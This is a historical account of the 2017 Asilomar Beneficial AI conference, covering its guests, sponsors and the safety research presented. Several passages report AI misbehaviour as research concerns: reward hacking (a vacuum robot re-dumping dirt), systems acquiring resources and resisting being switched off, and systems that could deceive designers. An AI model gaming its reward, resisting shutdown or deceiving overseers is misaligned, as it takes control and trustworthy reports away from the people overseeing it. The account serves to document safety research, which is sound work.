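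At least 22 of the 51 people on stage in the main programme had been in Puerto Rico, but they were unevenly spread. FLI had brought in many new people to discuss how to build human-level AI. Of the eight panellists on that subject, only Hassabis had been in Puerto Rico. The other seven included LeCun, Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratories had done much to develop deep learning. For the superintelligence panel, FLI relied mainly on people who had already discussed the subject in San Juan. Seven of the nine were returners, and only Chalmers and Ray Kurzweil of Google were new.

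### Who was new

The booklet lists 103 people who were not in the 2015 booklet. In its annual report, the Future of Life Institute claimed "even more high-level participants" than in Puerto Rico, and the names largely support this. Besides Page, the newcomers included Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Alphabet; Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn; and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Kahneman had won the Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences, and Sachs was a special adviser to the UN Secretary-General.

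The most important addition for the technical discussions was probably a group of deep learning researchers, whose field Open Philanthropy had thought under-represented among FLI's grant winners. Bengio, LeCun, Ng and Schmidhuber were new, as were Goodfellow, who invented a widely used way of generating images with neural networks, and Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine of Berkeley, who applied deep learning to robots. Sutskever, Hassabis and Legg had already brought some of this expertise to Puerto Rico.

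Established AI researchers from outside deep learning also came in larger numbers. The booklet identifies four current or former presidents of AAAI: Dietterich, Kambhampati, Mitchell and Veloso. Dietterich and Mitchell had also attended the Puerto Rico conference. At least six guests in the booklet were still working on doctorates.

FLI also invited far more people who worked on autonomous weapons. Goose directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, which had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and he had helped secure treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York, had co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, had campaigned for a ban at the UN. Beridze, who ran a UN centre on AI and robotics, had previously worked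 for the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. In Puerto Rico, Roff was the only person whose biography mentioned research on autonomous weapons.

Two other newcomers worked on harms that existing systems could cause. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research studied discrimination in data and how to hold people accountable for algorithms. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, had advised governments and civil society groups on AI, privacy and security. Of the two, only Crawford was on a panel at the main conference.

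Few participants still came from government. Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and Beridze worked for the UN's crime and justice research institute. Both were on Sunday's policy panel. Rees sat in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, but counts as an academic. The booklet includes no other serving legislators, and no ministers or officials from regulators.

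The nine people from civil society and think tanks included Romero, the executive director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), although the annual report calls him its president. Two others ran the Berggruen Institute, which studies political and cultural change. The philosopher William MacAskill ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, and another guest had founded a network for cancer patients. Only Romero, Goose and the lawyer Kay Firth-Butterfield had places in the main programme. None of the nine represented a trade union, although a whole session covered automation and jobs.

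A participant's account on the blog Slate Star Codex confirms a few of these names. The blogger describes sharing a car from the airport with the inventor of Ethereum, who must be Buterin, and a "UN chemical weapons inspector", who was probably Beridze. The blogger also met Chalmers.

### Who did not return

Thirty-one people listed in the 2015 booklet are missing from the 2017 one. The economics session lost the most speakers. Of the seven people on its programme in Puerto Rico, only Brynjolfsson and McAfee returned. Manyika, the economists Ajay Agrawal and Robin Hanson, the Oxford machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, and Vicarious co-founder Scott Phoenix did not. Sachs was the only new economist, so the number of economists fell from four to three while the conference almost doubled in size. The session did not shrink, because FLI filled it with computer scientists and executives.

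Two panellists from the Puerto Rico session on an intelligence explosion were also absent from Asilomar. Vernor Vinge was a science fiction author and retired computer scientist whose 1993 essay had popularised the idea of a technological singularity, a point beyond which AI makes the future impossible to predict. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College had a book on the same subject due out in 2015. Kurzweil, another well-known writer on the singularity, attended for the first time at Asilomar.

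FLI has not said why any of the 31 were absent. It may not have invited them, or they may have declined. Some organisations sent different people. Luke Muehlhauser, who was executive director of MIRI in 2015, did not return, but Soares, his successor, did. Howie Lempel had come to Puerto Rico from Open Philanthropy, and three of its staff came to Asilomar instead. Other organisations were no longer represented. The 2015 booklet listed two people from the investment firm Founders Fund, and the next one listed nobody from the firm.

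### Women and countries

Judging by names and pronouns, 28 of the 149 people in the 2017 booklet were women (19%), compared with at least 11 of the 77 in the 2015 booklet (14%). Seven of the 28 women were in both booklets, and the other 21 made up about a fifth of the 103 newcomers.

The share of women varied by profession. Five of the 37 people in university or public AI research were women, as were nine of the 43 in companies and laboratories. All three economists and both officials were men.

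Women made up a slightly smaller share of the people on stage than of those in the booklet. Eight of the 51 people in the main programme were women, and five of the eight appeared in the Sunday morning session on law, policy and ethics. Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, was the only woman on the human-level AI panel, and the superintelligence panel had none. The imbalance was greater in Puerto Rico, where the 2015 timetable names two women, Rossi and Roff, among 29 speakers and panellists.

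The biographies rarely give nationalities, so the guests can only be compared by where they had their main post. About two-thirds of those at Asilomar worked in the United States, seven of them at MIT. Another 30 had posts in Britain. Ten of these worked for DeepMind, which is based in London, 19 had posts in Oxford or Cambridge, and one, Boden, was at the University of Sussex.

The remaining countries had one or two people each: Canada, Switzerland, France, Germany, Spain, Austria, Iceland, Japan and Australia. The booklet doesn't show where a few guests worked, including Buterin and Hsueh. In Puerto Rico a little over a quarter of the guests had posts outside the United States, roughly the same share as at Asilomar, but almost all of those posts were in Britain, Canada or continental Europe.

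The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* recommends meetings of experts "from across the globe", but the guest list fell far short of that. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo was the only person with a main post in Asia. None of the biographies lists a main post in China, Russia, India, Africa or Latin America. Ng worked for Baidu, a Chinese company, but also taught at Stanford.

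A Slate Star Codex post from the time describes the attendees as mostly Americans and Europeans, some of them well connected in their own governments. During talks about how to prevent an arms race in AI, they realised that they had no comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. The blogger appealed for readers who had such contacts.

### Sponsors and their staff

All five sponsors were represented among the guests. Musk, Tallinn and Tamas have their own entries in the booklet. Tomaso Poggio directed the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, and Karnofsky, Dewey and Helen Toner worked for Open Philanthropy. Teller ran Musk's office at SpaceX and Tesla. These eight made up about 5% of the people listed in the booklet. Two more guests, Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, advised Open Philanthropy or worked for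 it part-time.

Some of the researchers at Asilomar depended on the sponsors for part of their income. Armstrong, Evans and Drexler held posts named after Tamas at the Future of Humanity Institute. Tallinn gave money to the same institute and to MIRI, which had five staff members listed in the booklet. Such ties were hard to avoid in 2017, when only a few donors paid for research on AI safety and most of them also supported the conference.

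Suleyman's assistant, Hoffman's chief of staff and Kurzweil's research director also have biographies and, like Teller, worked for another guest. Slate Star Codex mentions a girlfriend who came along and joined the discussion of the principles at another table. The total of about 150 participants therefore includes some people whom FLI probably invited because of someone else.

### Later posts

The biographies stop in January 2017, and many of the guests later took on larger roles in AI companies. Amodei and Clark left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who was at DeepMind in 2017, joined Anthropic in 2024, and Karnofsky followed in 2025. Musk founded xAI in 2023. In 2024 Suleyman became head of Microsoft AI and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Eight people from the guest list have served on OpenAI's board: Altman, Hoffman, Karnofsky, Musk, Sutskever, Toner, Zilis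 and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. In November 2023 McCauley, Sutskever, Toner and a fourth director removed Altman as chief executive, and he returned within a week. All of this can be explained without the conference. Altman, Musk and Sutskever helped found OpenAI more than a year before it, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017 as part of a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

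## The two-day workshop for grant recipients

FLI's grant recipients presented work at the workshop ranging from a mathematical model of how a robot could learn a person's preferences to a plan for a summit on jobs. Most speakers released their slides, and several had already published papers on the same work. The four who released nothing were Bostrom, Grace, Adrian Weller of Cambridge and Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

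Slides are good evidence of what a speaker planned to say, but they don't show what the speaker added, skipped or conceded when someone objected. The posted files may also differ from what the audience saw. The footers on Dietterich's slides are dated 12 January, a week after the talk, so someone may have revised the slides, or the software may have updated the date.

On Friday morning, Krakovna summarized the workshop for the newly arrived guests and invited them to chat with the researchers. The summary, *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (Krakovna, 2017), describes 16 of the 26 talks in a line or two each. These descriptions are useful but very brief, and for a few talks they are almost all that survives.

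### Teaching a robot what you want

Wednesday began with value learning. Many AI systems use reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error to maximize a reward, a score that their designers define. If the designers choose the score badly, it can lead to behaviour they didn't intend. A vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, for example, does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the system instead watches a person and looks for the reward function that would explain their behaviour.

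Russell spoke about a cooperative version of IRL, which he and his co-authors, including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, had published in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They found two flaws in ordinary IRL. The first is that a robot that copied the reward function of someone who drinks coffee every morning would want coffee itself. Designers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent objective of satisfying the person. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person does the task as efficiently as possible while the robot watches. This is a poor way to teach. A good teacher would slow down, explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is.

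Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game between a human and a robot. Its parts are:

- a set of states of the world, *s*;
- a set of actions for the human, *a*ᴴ, and another for the robot, *a*ᴿ;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants;
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which both players share;
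- the probabilities of the starting state and of θ, and a discount factor for later rewards.

Chance determines the starting state and θ. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. In every round both players see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The human therefore gains by teaching the robot, and the robot by learning, although the game doesn't reward teaching or learning separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information. They also proved that the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ.

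The main example is about making office supplies. To the human, *p* paperclips and *q* staples are worth θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*, with θ between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches her and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects her to act this way would conclude that θ is below 0.5. It would then use the average of those values, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution she makes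 one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

The paper also describes a simulation in which a demonstrator steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to act alone. An expert demonstrator drove straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the map. An instructive demonstrator gave up some reward to show the robot other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that had seen the instructive routes lost less reward from not knowing the true function. They did best when they expected the human to be good at the task but not perfect.

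No people took part in this experiment. Both demonstrators were algorithms, and the instructive one had a model of how the robot would interpret its route. The paper acknowledges that the best pair of strategies assumes a level of coordination that is "clearly infeasible in reality". The game also has only one human, who has fixed preferences and knows exactly what they are.

In slides for Friday's talk at the main conference, Russell (2017) presented the approach as three simple ideas. The robot's only objective is to realise human values, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its best source of information about them. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later reduced the computation needed by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.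 This made larger problems solvable, and in the solutions the human still taught the robot, which interpreted her actions as teaching.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

Evans's talk was about people who don't act on their own preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. Standard methods for inferring preferences treat any departure from the best choice as random noise. Noise is a poor explanation for a daily habit, so these methods may infer that the person is happy to smoke.

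Evans and colleagues built the mistakes into their model. They described how a person with false beliefs or poor self-control would plan, then inferred the person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their choices. They modeled poor self-control with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, and a larger *k* means more impatience. Such a person may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and then want the $100 after all when day 30 comes.

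Their test case is a walk to lunch. There are two identical doughnut shops, one slightly closer than the other, and a vegetarian café. The most direct route to the café goes past the second shop. The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not come from the paper. They are based on *k* being 1, a doughnut being worth 10 and a café meal being worth 27.

| Option | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value one step from the second shop |
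|---|---|---|---|
| First doughnut shop | 4 | 10/5 = 2.00 | – |
| Second doughnut shop | 5 | 10/6 = 1.67 | 10/2 = 5.00 |
| Café, direct route | 9 | 27/10 = 2.70 | 27/6 = 4.50 |
| Café, detour | 11 | 27/12 = 2.25 | – |

Alice is "naive", meaning she doesn't foresee her own changes of mind. She sets off for the café because 2.70 is the highest value at the start. One step from the second shop, the doughnut is worth 5.00 to her and the café only 4.50, so she stops for the doughnut. Her route makes no sense if she simply wanted a doughnut, because the first shop was closer, or if she wanted the café and had perfect self-control.

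Beth has the same tastes and impatience but is "sophisticated". She knows she would give in to the doughnut on the direct route, which is worth only 1.67 to her at the start, so she takes the detour, which is worth 2.25. If there were no detour, she would go to the first doughnut shop.

If Alice is naive and values a doughnut at 10, an observer can now infer that the café is worth more than 20 to her, or she would have gone straight to the first shop. It must also be worth less than 30, or she would have walked past the second one. The full model includes some randomness in Alice's choices and a separate payoff just after each meal, so it gives probabilities instead of sharp limits. It also concludes that Alice prefers the café, but not by much.

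The same walk can have other explanations. Alice may not have known that the first doughnut shop was open. If there is also a closed noodle shop on Beth's longer route, she may have gone that way for noodles and settled for the café when she found the shop closed. The model assigns each possibility a probability.

The researchers compared the model with the judgements of ordinary people. In one experiment, 120 participants already knew that the walker usually chose the café, and they rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. Participants in another experiment didn't have this information, and they rated explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences above temptation, as the model also predicted.

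A third experiment showed 50 people three walks, two of which ended at a doughnut shop. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker nevertheless preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. This is weaker support than it looks, because the participants may have been evenly split. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, and the usual margin for 50 people giving one answer each would be about 14. Another limitation is that the experiments test whether the model agrees with onlookers, who could be wrong about what the walker wants.

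At the workshop, Evans (2017) went beyond this paper in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, asking how a system can learn by trial and error without trying something catastrophic, such as injuring someone. In the proposed scheme, a person watches the system, blocks each dangerous action before it happens and gives the system a large penalty. A second program learns from these interventions which actions to block and eventually takes over from the person. Evans listed two unsolved problems: how much human time this would take, and whether the second program would recognise dangers unlike those it had seen.

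Researchers are still examining the assumption that people act well. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, study a person who is still learning the task and so does it badly at first. They prove that some methods can recover the person's preferences under certain assumptions, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

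FLI was one of several funders of these two projects. Evans and colleagues acknowledge an FLI grant and money from the US Navy's research office and DARPA, the US military research agency. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also name FLI and DARPA among their funders.

The other three speakers that morning looked for more direct ways to build morality into a system. According to Krakovna, Francesca Rossi proposed writing ethical laws as constraints on what a system may do. Vincent Conitzer, who held chairs in computer science, economics and philosophy at Duke, wanted to find patterns in people's ethical decisions and build those into AI systems. Weller asked whether people could first make their moral concepts more precise and consistent. Rossi's approach requires someone to decide what the laws are. Conitzer's risks copying the mistakes in the decisions it learns from, the problem Evans was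 trying to solve for everyday choices.

### Systems that modify themselves

Wednesday afternoon's session covered verification, self-modification and complexity. Krakovna summarised its central question as how AI systems can modify themselves while keeping their safety properties, and she described two answers.

Ramana Kumar, of the Australian research organisation Data61, was building a formal model to study self-referential reasoning. A cautious system might replace itself with a new version only after proving that the new version is safe. If both versions use the same rules of proof, the old one has to rely on conclusions reached by rules as powerful as its own. This is a problem because, in mathematical logic, a consistent formal system that can handle ordinary arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Kumar's project used proof-checking software to find out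 how much of this reliance can be justified.

Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA proposed a system that would make only small changes to itself and test each one before going further. This avoids the logical problem but gives a weaker assurance, because a test can miss a fault that appears only later or in untested circumstances.

Krakovna's summary leaves out the other four speakers in this session, Selman, Grace, Critch and Stefano Ermon of Stanford. According to the Future of Life Institute's booklet, Ermon worked on making good decisions under uncertainty. Critch worked on games between programs that can read each other's code and on logical uncertainty, which is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

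### Knowing when not to trust a prediction

On Thursday morning, several speakers discussed a practical weakness of machine learning. A program trained to sort pictures into a thousand categories puts every new picture into one of them, so it mislabels any picture that belongs to none. The Future of Life Institute calls this the "open category problem" in an article about Dietterich's project.

Dietterich presented work with Alan Fern and two others at Oregon State University. Fern, Dietterich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, started from conformal prediction, an existing method that gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. It works as follows:

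1. Set aside some of the labelled training examples and train the classifier on the rest.
2. For each example set aside, calculate a score for how odd it looks with its correct label.
3. For each label, choose a cut-off so that only a small share of the examples, say 5%, score higher.
4. For a new item, keep every label whose score is below its cut-off.

If new items come from the same source as the training data, the correct label will be in the set about 95% of the time. An item from an unknown category has no correct label, so the ideal result is an empty set.

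The team tested whether this happens in practice. They trained AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, on cats, dogs, fictional animals and string beans, and then showed it mushrooms. They also trained simpler classifiers on standard datasets, including one of handwritten digits, with some categories left out. They measured ambiguity by subtracting one from the number of labels in the set, then dividing the result by one less than the number of known categories. With four known categories, an empty set scores −1/3, a single label scores 0 and all four labels score 1. For the digits, the average was below zero but "far from perfect", and the team concluded that standard conformal prediction cannot reliably detect inputs from unknown categories.

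They therefore proposed putting a separate anomaly detector, a program that looks for unusual data, in front of the classifier. It would first check whether an item was of a known kind. If it was, conformal prediction would choose a label as before. If not, or if more than one label remained possible, the system would raise an alarm.

The team still had to decide which anomaly detector to use. Published comparisons are hard to interpret because a method can do well on one dataset and badly on another. The team took standard datasets, labeled some categories normal and the rest anomalous, and built 25,685 test sets from them. The test sets varied in how closely the anomalies resembled normal data, how common they were, how tightly they clustered and how many irrelevant measurements the data contained. The team compared eight methods while controlling for these differences. Isolation Forest,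 which looks for points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, performed slightly better than the others. LODA was almost as good and extremely efficient, while two methods that draw a boundary around the normal data did surprisingly poorly.

The benchmark is the strongest part of the project, because the researchers chose the conditions instead of relying on a few convenient examples. They had not yet shown that the combined system worked, and they still listed detecting new categories with it as a next step. On an undated page about his research, Dietterich lists FLI among the funders of his work on anomaly detection and says he went on to study how the problem changes with deep learning.

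Percy Liang of Stanford began with the concern that a model with a 1% error rate may still be unsafe, a point made in *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* (Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2017). An adversary can look for the cases where the model fails. An AI system searching for the highest score can also find them, because the search favors options that the model mistakenly scores too high.

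One of Liang's two remedies was a model that either gives the correct answer or outputs "don't know". In principle, the model would compare every rule that fits its training data perfectly and answer only when they all agree. Checking every rule takes too long, so Liang's group used a suitable random method to pick two and had the model answer only when those two agreed. They tested this on geography questions, such as the population of Texas, with 800 examples for training and 280 for testing. The method assumes that one of the rules it can choose from is perfect, which is unlikely for most messy real-world tasks.

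Liang's other remedy was a way to estimate how often a model is wrong on new, unlabelled data. Suppose a system has three kinds of evidence about each item. If all three point to the same answer, it is probably right, and if they disagree, the error rate is probably high. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang turned this into a calculation that can work even when the new data are very different from the training data. The three kinds of evidence must be independent of one another once the correct answer is known, because if they share a flaw, they can agree and still be wrong. Liang ended by asking whether researchers could weaken the assumptions.

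The other approaches in this session were more defensive. Krakovna summarised the advice of Fuxin Li, also of Oregon State University, as "Never do extrapolation!" Li wanted to test whether each item was normal or had been designed to fool the system. Brian Ziebart recommended pessimism, which meant preparing for the worst case still consistent with earlier observations. But a system that doesn't go beyond familiar data will also be less useful. Veloso and Long Ouyang spoke in the same session, but Krakovna's summary doesn't cover their talks.

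### Keeping control of more capable systems

Paul Christiano's talk that morning had a much wider scope. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) asked whether researchers could take any working AI system and build a version that is aligned, meaning it does what people want, and nearly as efficient as the original. The method would also have to keep working as the underlying techniques improved.

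Christiano gave a practical reason for demanding efficiency. If aligned systems cost much more or perform much worse than unaligned ones, developers will have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems will gain influence. Society would then have to solve a legal and political problem, whose difficulty would depend on how far technical work had reduced these differences.

He proposed building up the reward function for reinforcement learning in stages. A human expert first trains a weak system by demonstration or feedback. The expert and the system then work together, taking longer over each decision, to find better decisions than the system would make alone. This team trains a more capable system, and the process repeats, so that no one has to supervise a system far beyond their own ability without help.

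The expert has to train the weaker system reliably, and the team has to outperform that system while staying aligned. A small error at one stage may grow at the next. Christiano listed these as open problems, along with making learning robust and reducing the amount of human feedback it needs.

Krakovna placed this talk under value learning and described it as relying less on people by using semi-supervised learning, which combines a little human feedback with a lot of unlabelled data. Semi-supervised learning was one item on Christiano's list, not his main idea. Krakovna's one-line descriptions of other talks may be just as selective.

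Christiano soon had results for an early part of this programme. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a University of Cambridge notice for a seminar that November, describes a paper by Christiano and others in which algorithms learned simulated robotics tasks and Atari games from human preferences, without a goal specified in advance.

### Governance, education and prediction

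Thursday afternoon was less technical. Two of the talks were about weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Campaigners and diplomats often demand "meaningful human control" over such weapons without agreeing on what it means. Krakovna reports that Roff tried to define it at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. The distinction matters because a commander may firmly control the purpose of a campaign while nobody checks an individual attack. Asaro asked who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, and wanted autonomy, agency and liability clearly defined first.

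Bostrom described what a good policy for the transition to machine intelligence should achieve. Krakovna summarized his goals as efficiency, coordination and the common good. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, he and his co-authors had recently published reports on this subject, openness in AI development, and races between developers.

The remaining two projects in this session aimed mainly to bring people together. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, was organising a summit on job automation for people from several disciplines. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, had used his grant for a series of workshops with the Hastings Center, a research institute for bioethics. The Hastings Center's final report on the project, *Control and Responsible Innovation*, describes experts who knew the people in their own field but not those working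 on similar problems elsewhere. It credits the workshops with a "seminal role" in creating an international AI safety community. That claim comes from the project itself and is difficult to test, because FLI's own conferences brought together many of the same kinds of people.

Salamon and Christiano then spoke about education and discussed how to train and mentor safety researchers. Their moderator, Critch, had co-founded CFAR, the organisation Salamon represented, so the three already shared an approach.

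Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford gave the final talk, on what the Future of Humanity Institute calls "decision-relevant uncertainty". The aim was to find the uncertain questions whose answers affect what people should do. For instance, a donor choosing between two research programmes may need to know which kind of AI will come first but not the exact year. Cotton-Barratt then joined a panel on prediction with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Aguirre, who had co-founded the forecasting website Metaculus.

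### The lightning talks and the panels

Wednesday's lightning talks brought in researchers who were not there mainly to report on a grant. Dario Amodei used his to promote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper he had written with Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and three others. Amodei (2017), in *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe*, lists its five problems:

- avoiding negative side effects, or damage to things that the goal leaves out;
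- reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend;
- scalable supervision, for tasks that people can check only occasionally;
- safe exploration, or trying new actions without causing a disaster;
- distributional shift, when a system meets conditions unlike those in its training.

Amodei illustrated some of the problems with videos from OpenAI Universe, a collection of games and other software for training AI systems. He wanted to show that researchers could study them experimentally with existing systems. Several grant recipients were already doing so. Evans was working on safe exploration, Christiano on scalable supervision, and Dietterich, Liang, Li and Ziebart on distributional shift. The paper also influenced FLI's view of the field. Mallah (2017), a survey of safety research, borrowed heavily from it and from MIRI's research agendas. Mallah last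 edited the survey two days before the workshop, after comments from Critch, Selman, Jan Leike and others.

The other lightning talks were by Critch, Dafoe, Walsh, Schmidhuber, Eric Drexler and Catherine Olsson of OpenAI.

The panels are much harder to reconstruct than the talks, because there are no recordings and panellists don't usually prepare slides. Conn gives only the panels' titles and members. Some of the talks show which questions the speaker wanted the others to answer. On his last slide, Dietterich asked what a system should do after an alarm and how to prove that the result would be safe. Evans had suggested the day before that a person could step in before a dangerous action, which would be one possible response to an alarm. It is unknown whether anyone at Asilomar connected the two ideas.

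Wednesday morning's panel on whether people will ever build human-level AI consisted of Dietterich, Veloso, Selman and Schmidhuber. The first three had all served on AAAI's sceptical 2009 panel. Selman had since become more concerned, but there is no comparable evidence that Dietterich or Veloso had.

That afternoon Walsh joined the six speakers on verification and self-modification to discuss recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. The panel's title listed a fast takeoff, a slow takeoff and no takeoff as possible outcomes. In a fast takeoff the system would become far more capable before people had time to react.

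The usefulness of the research presented just before depends on whether there is an AI takeoff and how fast it is. Steunebrink's plan to test every small change suits a slow takeoff, because there is time to check the results. In a fast one, people could not supervise the tests, and a proof obtained in advance, of the kind Ramana Kumar was studying, would be more valuable. If there is no takeoff, both projects could still be useful for ordinary software that updates itself. This comparison is not evidence of how the panellists voted, or whether they did.

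Thursday morning ended with the red-team panel on AGI, which consisted of Amodei, Drexler, Leike, Liang and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Amodei and Liang had both presented problems that researchers could investigate with existing machine learning. Leike was one of Evans's collaborators. MIRI focused more on the mathematical theory of highly capable systems, so Yudkowsky's perspective probably differed most from the others'. He and Leike gave no talks at the workshop, and Drexler released no slides.

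The panel therefore included people who could have disagreed about how similar AGI's faults would be to those of present systems. One view is that present faults, such as reward hacking, are early forms of the ones AGI would have, so fixing them now is good practice. The opposing view is that a system able to understand and deceive its designers would fail in new ways that experiments on weak systems cannot reveal. A red team would naturally argue about this, but no account of what they said has been published.

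Leike continued to work on the more experimental side. In 2018 he was the lead author of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which proposes that a system should first learn a reward function from its user's feedback. The paper draws on earlier work by Russell, Amodei and Christiano, who had all spoken at the workshop.

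## The sessions on human-level AI, superintelligence and technical safety

Three of Friday morning's five talks were about AI research itself, and Saturday's two plenary sessions covered human-level AI and then superintelligence. FLI posted talks only after editing the videos and getting the speaker's approval. Conn links to slides by Bengio, Krakovna, Russell, LeCun, Bostrom and Tallinn, only to video for Hassabis and Kurzweil, and to neither for Legg. Slides record a speaker's argument much better than the objections to it, which have to come from the other talks or from what participants said elsewhere.

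### Bengio and Krakovna on the state of research

In *Creating Human-Level AI*, Bengio (2017) argued that human-level AI was "still far away" despite breakthroughs in speech recognition, vision and translation. As an example of success, he cited Google's new translation system, which people rated well above the older one. He also singled out attention, a technique in which a network gives each part of its input a weight so that it can focus on some parts more than others.

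Bengio explained why deep learning works. Pictures and sentences vary in so many ways that no training set could cover every combination, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. Deep networks avoid this problem by learning features separately and combining them. A network can learn what glasses look like without seeing them on every kind of face. If there are *n* features and each takes about *k* parameters, the number of examples the network needs grows roughly with *n* × *k*. Methods that have to learn each region of the input separately need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For instance, 20 yes-or-no features produce more than a million combinations, but the network only has to learn the 20 features. This works only if the world breaks down into such features, which Bengio presented as an assumption.

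He thought the field was far from its goal because every industrial success so far had relied on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. Networks trained this way pick up superficial clues. One might report an animal whenever it sees greenery in the background, and such networks are easy to fool. A two-year-old, by contrast, understands simple physics without any labels. Bengio's list of what was missing included:

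- learning with less supervision, and finding the causes behind what a system observes;
- planning over several time scales at once;
- language understanding that draws on knowledge of the world;
- learning from a single example;
- enough computing power for models that could hold as much knowledge as a person;
- predictive models good enough to reason about dangerous situations that a system has rarely seen.

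Bengio then said that an AI system could in principle understand the world without influencing it much, but that people will want systems that act, and those will need to take human values into account. He concluded that the systems will have to learn these values because people disagree about ethics. That doesn't quite follow, since a system that learns from people who disagree still needs some rule for whose values count. Bengio left this open and asked how to train "wise AI".

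After his list of what machines couldn't yet do, Krakovna spoke about problems that grow as machines become more capable. In summarizing the workshop, she sorted the grant recipients' work into value learning, self-modification, anomaly detection and governance, without ranking the categories. The main message was that capable people in universities, non-profits and companies were already working on these problems, though much remained to be done.

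Some researchers had kept quiet about their interest in AI safety. According to Slate Star Codex, one of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on safety research. The speaker, whom the blogger doesn't name, mentioned a postdoc who had hidden this interest from a professor, then found out that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else.

### Russell's case for uncertain machines

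In *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) argued that AI research makes a fundamental mistake by usually taking a system's objective as given, as do economics, statistics and control theory. He assumed that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than people, because they will use more information and look further ahead. If such a system's objective were slightly wrong, it would be extremely good at achieving something nobody wanted. Russell added that almost any objective gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and to stay switched on, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

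Russell went through ten reasons people give for ignoring the problem. In response to the claim that superintelligence will never happen, he pointed out that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine", and that the next day Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it is not evidence that superintelligence is possible. Another reason was that worrying about the problem is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a comparison Andrew Ng had made popular. Russell replied that the situation was more like spending billions to move humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe.

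In one of his weaker replies, he answered the claim that nobody can control research by saying that people don't genetically engineer humans. Less than two years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The example now supports both sides, since the experiment went ahead but was punished.

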